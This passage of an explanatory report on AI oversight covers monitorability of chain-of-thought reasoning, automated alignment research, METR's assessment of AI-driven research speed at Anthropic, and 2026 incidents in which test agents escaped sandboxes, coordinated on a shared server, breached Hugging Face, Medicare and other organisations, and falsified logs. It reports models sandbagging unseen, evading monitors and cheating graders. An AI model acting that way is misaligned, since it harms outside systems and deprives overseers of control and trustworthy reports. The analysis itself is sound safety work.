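Intermediate steps help a lot, but each further 400 points in the gap still cuts the chance of success by about 42 percent. If the game favoured neither side, intermediate steps would not help, and the overseer would succeed only 9 percent of the time at a gap of 400 points.

The published estimates are uncertain. The general ratings of the models that Engels and colleagues tested differed by at most 274 points, so the figures for 400 points assume that the trends continue beyond the data. The opponents were also playing an assigned role, and many of the hidden faults in Backdoor Code would have been obvious to a person. As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, nobody knows how far up the scale a superintelligence would be. A rating based on people's votes might not measure it, since people would have to recognise which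 answers were better.

Some results are encouraging. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but not noticeably better opponents. In Backdoor Code, they produced more faults that worked, but these were no harder to detect. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight around tasks like these, where extra ability helps the overseer more than the opponent. This could work for AI overseers that improve along with the systems they check, provided they are trustworthy. It would help unaided people less, because their abilities would stay much the same.

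### Whether overseers can trust what they observe

Even a skilled overseer can be misled if a system behaves differently during tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly, such as by secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in their tests. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers showed that this evaluation awareness made covert actions less common, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

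A model that rarely misbehaves in tests can misbehave much more often in real work. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of tasks when it thinks they are real and in 0.4 percent when it thinks they are tests. If it recognises 95 percent of tests and never mistakes real work for a test, overseers will see it misbehave in about 0.9 percent of tests, less than a tenth of the rate in real work.

The researchers knew about the models' suspicions because the models wrote them down. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions, usually with the help of another AI model. This works only if the text reveals the reasoning that affects what the model does.

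OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reported that monitoring the model's chain of thought had become less reliable. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card describes a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the written reasoning.

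Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and considers it better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

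However, the number of flags also depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor can detect. If two models each misbehave 100 times and the monitor catches 80 cases from the first but only 40 from the second, the second gets half as many flags without behaving any better. OpenAI's conclusion also rests on other alignment tests, so it may still be right. But if the monitors rely partly on the models' written reasoning, and that reasoning has become less informative, a drop in flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour.

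Future models may be even harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped Transformers", which let a model run its data through the same layers repeatedly and so do more of its thinking without writing it down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might follow its example and take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of advanced AI, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI says that it wants to keep written reasoning useful for monitoring, but that developers also need other ways to audit models.

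### Automated researchers and known failures

Experiments on correcting models have produced more favourable results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception, reward hacking, revealing private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on the smaller model and using the scores from several safety tests to choose what to try next.

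The agents succeeded on all ten failures. In every case, the best-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly all of them also appeared in audits with Petri, a tool that tests models in adversarial conversations. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 percent. But the human researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

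The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them, and some were harder to reduce than others. In additional runs on sycophancy, for example, the complete system closed less than a third of the gap.

In most of these experiments, a strong model corrected weaker ones, the reverse of what people would face with a superintelligence. Chen and colleagues also tried the harder direction by having Claude Sonnet 5 produce training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full training. The result is promising, but Claude Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the early version's score on that same audit. The two models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a much smaller gap than the overseers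 of a superintelligence would face.

Monitors found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as their results came from those attempts. In most cases the agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, though some tried to mislead the automated reviewer. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system more intent on a high score might tamper with the evaluation.

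The larger limitation is that the agents had tests for all ten failures. Bowkis and colleagues, who have doubts about automating alignment research that people can't easily check, distinguish research that finds no solution from research with errors that nobody notices. A good test at least lets people know when a method has failed, but without one the agents have no score to improve and people may not know that there is a problem.

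An unseen test of deception can show that a method reduces deception in general, not just in the original tests, but not whether it prevents a different failure that nobody has thought of. Reducing one failure can make another worse, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on all ten failures together.

In a stricter experiment, agents would work on nine of the ten failures, and researchers would then check whether the tenth had also improved. An improvement would be some evidence that the methods change a model's behaviour more broadly. But researchers would still have to choose the tenth failure from those they already knew about, and a superintelligence's failures might depend on abilities that no current model has.

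Rare failures are also easy to miss. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks. An audit of 1,000 tasks would have about a 1 percent chance of catching the failure, but after release it would happen about 100 times in ten million tasks. Some failures may appear only when an agent works on a project for days, so researchers would need many long and expensive runs to study them. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

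One proposal is to train a model to predict the failures of each new generation of AI from what people knew about earlier ones. Developers could check its predictions against generations they have already built, and use it to decide which tests to write first. Its past accuracy would be least informative about a system far more capable than any earlier generation.

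## Measurements of AI-driven research inside the laboratories

A safety audit is less useful if the laboratory has trained its next model before the audit ends. How often that happens depends on how fast research moves inside a few companies, and outsiders have mostly had to rely on what those companies chose to publish. In August 2026, Anthropic let an outside group, METR, examine its internal data. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

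METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR takes no payment for this work, though developers give it access to their models and credits to run them.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for about eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed employees and saw data on each stage of training and the computing power it used, forecasts for a future model, and test scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models: Model 2, which finished training in July; Model 3, which finished in August or September; and Model 4, which finished in September or October. Anthropic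 therefore completed at least one new model while METR was still studying the earlier ones.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. This range is a judgement by METR's staff, who disagreed among themselves, though some accounts present it as a confidence interval.

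### How the capability index works

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. It gives each model an ability score and each test a difficulty score, chosen to best reproduce the models' actual test results. Researchers can then compare models that took different sets of tests, as long as the sets overlap.

Suppose a model's expected score on a test is 1 / (1 + e^(−G/10)), where G is the model's ability minus the test's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent, and one 10 points higher scores 73 percent. But a model 40 points above the test scores 98 percent, and another 10 points raise that only to 99 percent. Anthropic therefore has to keep adding harder tests to the index so that differences between its best models remain measurable.

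METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The table shows what each figure would mean for a three-month safety check.

| Speed-up | Progress in a year, in months at the old pace | Progress during a three-month check, in months at the old pace |
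|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's overall range) | 15.6 | 3.9 |
| 1.5 (low end of the AECI interval) | 18 | 4.5 |
| 1.9 (AECI estimate) | 22.8 | 5.7 |
| 2.8 (high end of the AECI interval) | 33.6 | 8.4 |
| 3 (high end of METR's overall range) | 36 | 9 |

Even at the lowest figure, the same check would have to cover more change than it used to. To keep up with research moving at 1.9 times its earlier pace, the laboratory would have to finish in about seven weeks a check that used to take three months.

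### How firm the estimate is

The result depends on where the analyst places the break between the old and new pace. Anthropic tried several breaks in the spring of 2026, after it had built Claude Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose by a factor of 1.86, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose by a factor of 4.28, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. Only two months separated the releases of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so the second increase mostly reflects one large jump.

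A one-time jump can also look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, and one unusually good model adds 8 more. The index rises 23 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual rate, but growth could return to 15 the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a jump at Mythos, with no other change of pace, could explain the scores of the models Anthropic has released. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, because their scores continue along the steeper line.

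METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's own figure of 1.7, given in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes the difference to its inclusion of those new models, which Anthropic had not yet released. Including them makes sense because a company does its research with its best models, not only with the ones it sells. But the strongest evidence for a lasting change therefore comes from a few models that nobody outside the company can test.

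The best public models from all developers show a smaller change. Epoch AI, which maintains the original index, reported in September 2026 that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose by 17 points, or about 16 a year. The two indexes use different tests, and Anthropic could have sped up while the industry's best models did not, for instance if it was catching up. Still, a doubling of the pace across the industry should eventually appear in public scores.

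METR gives other reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, making the recent pace look faster by comparison. If the typical rate was 20 points a year instead of 15.5, a current rate of 29 would be a speed-up of about 1.5 times. The tasks in the AECI also tend to have results that are easy to check, and METR is less certain about progress on broader, less well-defined work. A superintelligence, and anyone trying to check it, would need to be good at both kinds of work.

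METR could also be underestimating the acceleration. Some of the growth rates it saw had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR had also thought a clear acceleration unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on computing power, so it was not looking to confirm an existing belief.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

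METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, Infobae reports, though METR considers this number very uncertain.

The public part of the argument consists mostly of ruling out other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more computing power each year, but it had also done so before October 2025, and steady growth in an input would not by itself make progress accelerate. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not account for why it has lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

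Ruling out other explanations works well for computing power, which a company can measure, but less well for many small improvements that happened to arrive together, such as better management, better data and several modest discoveries. METR may have had evidence against these too, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure.

If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, then the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. AI would therefore be making research about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, not 1.9 times. METR interprets its interviews and surveys as suggesting that AI use has doubled the pace.

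One doubling also does not show that the loop will keep accelerating. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but wrote in her own name, and had neither worked on the assessment nor seen the unredacted version. Her conclusion depends on that condition, and a line that steepened once could reflect either a lasting but limited gain from AI assistance or the early part of a curve that keeps getting steeper. Telling them apart would require measuring how much each new model speeds up research.

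METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It says it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion, so economists who expect a shortage of computing power for experiments cannot yet check their models against it.

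### Why staff estimates are poor evidence

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double the figure staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

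Infobae reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. If AI speeds up half of a researcher's work 12-fold and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes about 54 percent of the original time, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. An employee thinking only of the first half could still honestly answer "12".

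People may also misjudge AI's effect on the part of their work they have in mind. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects they had in mind its earlier findings that people's sense of how much AI helps them can differ from the measured effect. An early look at respondents' public work also suggested that some of the highest estimates were too high.

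Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that each of its engineers was producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company added that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined what the same figure would imply if each line were as good and as concise as before. Under every economic model he tried, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's total output.

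Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The assumption about quality matters most, because an agent can easily write 80 lines of code where a person would have written 20.

### How much research AI does alone

AI could speed up research equally by assisting people or by working alone, but the difference matters for control because people who direct each step see at least part of the work. People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, summarized METR's findings in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

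Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, by its R&D Automation Index, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude still worked under human supervision when it led. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, so a bias in those models could affect the measurement of what they do.

The index also measures how much work Claude leads, not how fast research goes. If AI instantly finished a quarter of a project, the remaining three-quarters would take as long as before, and the project would go only a third faster. Doubling the speed would require large gains on the work that people still lead, which fits what METR heard about assistance. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. His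 extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the ones Claude already leads. Companies usually automate the easiest tasks first, so the trend could well slow.

OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration*, a post of September 2026, announcing that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

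The frequent interventions make the intern less impressive but easier to oversee. When people step in to rescue a task, they may also notice that the agent has misunderstood its instructions. As agents become more reliable, a laboratory saves time partly because people step in less often, but it also loses these chances to catch misunderstandings unless it adds deliberate checks.

Outside tests have so far found that agents are much better at engineering than at research judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way.

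Two case studies are too few to estimate a success rate, and the laboratories have built stronger models since. The design is still useful because the judges had already worked on the questions themselves and the agents could not look up the answers. The studies also show why a capability index could start rising twice as fast without research speeding up as much. Working code raises a score on a coding test, but a project whose code all works can still reach a conclusion that an expert would not accept.

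In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which would be surprising if its models were quickly becoming better researchers. His reading does not directly contradict METR's, since he was looking at a different company and did not have Anthropic's unreleased models. A flat score could also mean that the tasks are too hard for partial progress to show. Still, his reading is a reason not to treat one company's test scores as a measure of AI research everywhere.

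### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

Anthropic has committed to act on measurements like these. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. By the time its models reach that threshold, the company plans to have made them harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, as Rodriguez describes.

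Cotra summarises the threshold, in the version that took effect in July 2026, as two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report placed the company below this threshold. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. It had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests were "saturating", or no longer registering improvements.

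METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day as the main assessment. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is meant to prompt preparations before the danger arrives.

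Part of the disagreement may come from using different baselines. Anthropic's August statement compared research with AI to research without it, while the threshold in its policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained progress in the past. On the rough calculation above, AI made research only about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI, while progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic could therefore be below 2 on the first measure and very close to 2 on the second.

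The policy's wording is also open to dispute. It refers to overall progress, while METR's estimate covers well-defined tasks. It also refers to the fastest sustained rate in the past, and METR suspects that its baseline period was unusually slow. Both points favour Anthropic's view that it had not yet crossed the threshold. However, the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, and METR saw nothing likely to stop progress from speeding up further. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

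With an estimate of 2 and a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, no measurement available in November could show whether the company was above or below the threshold of 2. The threshold therefore gives less warning than it seems to, because a company that waited for clear proof could cross it well before having that proof. Acting once a crossing became plausible would sometimes mean preparing too early, which would take money and time, but the preparations could be undone.

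METR (2026) had reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February Risk Report in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about risk, and its argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR now believes that something close to this has happened.

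McCandlish wrote on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its policy. That analysis could settle the matter only if Anthropic specified which past rate it counts as the fastest sustained one and how it weighs tasks that are hard to score.

### What outside monitoring achieved

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

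McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, he defends them by saying that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This concern is reasonable, and it will become more serious if AI research methods become more powerful. But it applies most strongly to the most important evidence, so under these terms outsiders will tend to see less as the risks grow. A second reviewer with the same access could check METR's reasoning without anyone publishing the details. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described terms in October that let METR publicly dispute a redaction. That would help less, because readers still could not judge who was right.

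Another problem is that METR's review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July appeared 113 days later. At twice its old pace, the company would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months. It had also finished training at least two more models. A four-month delay is tolerable when the question is whether a trend has changed, but it would be far too long if a dangerous model were already helping to build its successor.

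METR spent some of that time learning how Anthropic's data worked, which will take less time in future. But part of the delay is unavoidable, because a change in slope shows up only after several models have followed the new trend. If each model also speeds up the arrival of the next, the data will come in faster, but there will be less time to act on it.

METR's access to unreleased models made the case for a lasting acceleration much stronger than public data alone would have. Without that access, Anthropic's August statement would have been the best information available. But Anthropic invited the reviewers, chose what they could publish, and was free to keep training while they worked. No outside group has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google, so a similar acceleration there could go unnoticed for longer.

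## What the 2026 incidents show about detecting and stopping AI agents

In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside systems without authorisation, and agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing took actions it had not approved. People may have only hours to respond when an agent is breaking into a computer, whereas METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to establish that research there had sped up. The useful questions about each case are whether anyone foresaw the behaviour, who noticed it, how long that took and what stopped it.

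### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and use security flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. OpenAI had switched off several of the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

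The agents shared a server that supplied them with software, and some began using it to leave each other messages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

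The attackers reached private code and the credentials for several of Hugging Face's internal services. However, the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seem to relate to security tests like ExploitGym, according to a statement quoted in security expert Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as reward hacking by agents that were looking online for the solutions to their tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who investigated for METR with OpenAI's cooperation, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Many agents had tasks that could not be completed as intended. They worked out the answers another way within hours, but expected the scoring program to read the records of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. They were looking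 for clues on Hugging Face about how to fool it.

The investigators used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified about 60 percent as mainly trying to understand or obtain the scorer, and about 30 percent as mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' work. The investigators did not check these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

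The agents were also wrong to think the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so they could have earned the same scores without the attack by submitting the answers they already had.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One decided to continue anyway because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a person, and only three to six that considered it. This weakens the case for any plan that relies on AI agents to report each other, at least when they are copies of the same model and nobody has trained them to report or given them an obvious way to do it.

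### The warnings OpenAI had

People had foreseen this kind of behaviour in general terms. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) notes that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. OpenAI built its sandboxes partly to prevent unauthorised network activity, and researchers had known about reward hacking for at least a decade. But OpenAI had not planned for agents in separate tests to find each other and work together.

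It did have warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using the shared server as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it failed, and the next day staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it.

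OpenAI then rebuilt the server, which erased the messages, and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It restarted its security tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet by another route and set up a new message board.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July problem did not know about the message board or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The 27 June alarm is the most troubling of these for human control, because staff had noticed the activity, identified its source and could have stopped the test two weeks before the attack, but they misjudged how serious it was.

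The July repair also shows how a control method can fail when it assumes a system will keep behaving as it did before. OpenAI had closed the known route, but the research model had been trained while agents could use the earlier message board, and erasing the messages did not change what the model had learned. OpenAI later found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had become more common during one of the training runs behind that model.

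OpenAI could also have looked more closely at the test itself. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this unsolved group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. Removing impossible tasks, or giving agents an acceptable way to report them, might have prevented much of the trouble without better monitoring.

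### How long people took to notice

The table shows how long people took to notice each kind of unauthorised activity. The first five rows describe stages of the Hugging Face case.

| Activity | Began | When people noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents leave each other messages | 12 May | Around 26 May, by an OpenAI team | About 2 weeks |
| Agents gain administrator control of the shared server | 26 June | 5 July, after the server failed | 9 days |
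| Agents regain internet access after the repair | 8 July | 19 July, after a security alarm | 11 days |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July, by Hugging Face | About 2 days |
| The same break-in, traced to OpenAI's agents | 11 July | 20 July, by OpenAI | 9 days |
| OpenAI's agents access a Medicare portal | 18 June | August, by OpenAI | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | April or later | By 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed it | At most 17 weeks |

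Hugging Face noticed the break-in much sooner than OpenAI did. It uses language models to sort security alerts, and several related signals together revealed the attack. Even so, the agents had spent most of a weekend inside its systems. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in there had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's alarm on 19 July was about agents that were still attacking its own systems, and at first nobody connected it with the break-in. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced, and the companies realised that they might be investigating the same incident.

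They found the source quickly once they compared evidence, but rival companies or governments might be unwilling to share theirs. Schneier thinks the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it when it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, so in a tenser situation officials might have had to respond before they knew who was responsible.

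Working out what the agents had done was also difficult. By its own account, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents had taken over four and a half days. It first tried to analyse them with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

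Wijk and colleagues collected about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of this material, although it was one of the two models behind the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they could not rule out that it had.

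About 7 percent of the records also contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious experiments meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. But the same technique could mislead a human investigator, so developers need to keep records where agents cannot alter them.

### What stopped the agents

Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, but most of the attacking agents had already stopped by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board ended their runs at the same time, and by early that morning all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down, but do not know which one. The attack might have gone much further if the agents had kept running.

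OpenAI's agents continued to attack the company's own systems until 19 July. A security tool raised that day's alarm at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool. An agent that used such credentials to disable the tool could have prevented the next alarm.

Some of the agents active that day ran on a different research model. They found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A laboratory that replaces a model therefore also has to remove what the old model's agents left behind, or the new model may start with whatever access the old one gained.

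OpenAI blocked the test completely on 20 July, but took longer to shut down the research model and related models. It reported on 23 July that all work using these models had stopped, and on 25 July it ended training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version. Shutting down a model requires finding every copy. This took OpenAI nine days, even though the copies were on its own computers and it does not report that any resisted shutdown.

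OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so detecting it is weaker evidence that the system would detect a new one. The monitoring also depends on models writing down revealing thoughts, which OpenAI's newer model Astra does less often.

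The change to OpenAI's response rules may matter more. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. When an alert pages staff, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Pausing is now the default for these alerts, whereas the 27 June test kept running because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it.

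Responding within an hour would have been fast enough in July, because the agents took nearly 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrative control across several groups of machines. Agents ten times as fast would take 78 minutes, but agents twenty times as fast would take 39 minutes, and a one-hour response would come too late. Against much faster systems, an automatic rule would have to stop the activity before people investigate.

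### Medicare, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

On 18 June, agents at OpenAI accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, too late for an off switch to undo it. It told the government on 10 September, at least ten days after finding out and 84 days after the access. Until then, officials had no warning from OpenAI to check their own systems. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed government sites.

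In the Anthropic case, three models breached three real organisations during security tests that the company had misconfigured. According to a July report by Anadolu Agency, the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally, and the tests dated back to April. The problem therefore extended beyond OpenAI and beyond a single unusual model. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Switching off the model would not have removed the package, so the systems' owners also needed to know it was there.

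Neither of these cases shows how common such behaviour is, because nobody has said how many comparable tests went without incident. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, examined 122 test runs and found that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10, or about 8 percent. With so few runs, the underlying rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 4 to 14 percent.

Developers run tests in very large numbers, so even a rate of 8 percent can produce many unsanctioned actions. If each run independently carried that risk, the chance of at least one unsanctioned action in 50 runs would be about 99 percent. OpenAI reports that its normal product safeguards can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. Cutting an 8 percent rate by a factor of 100 would still leave about eight cases in every 10,000 runs. The runs might not stay independent, since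 at OpenAI one agent's discovery quickly spread to hundreds of others.

### Whether the cases apply to a superintelligence

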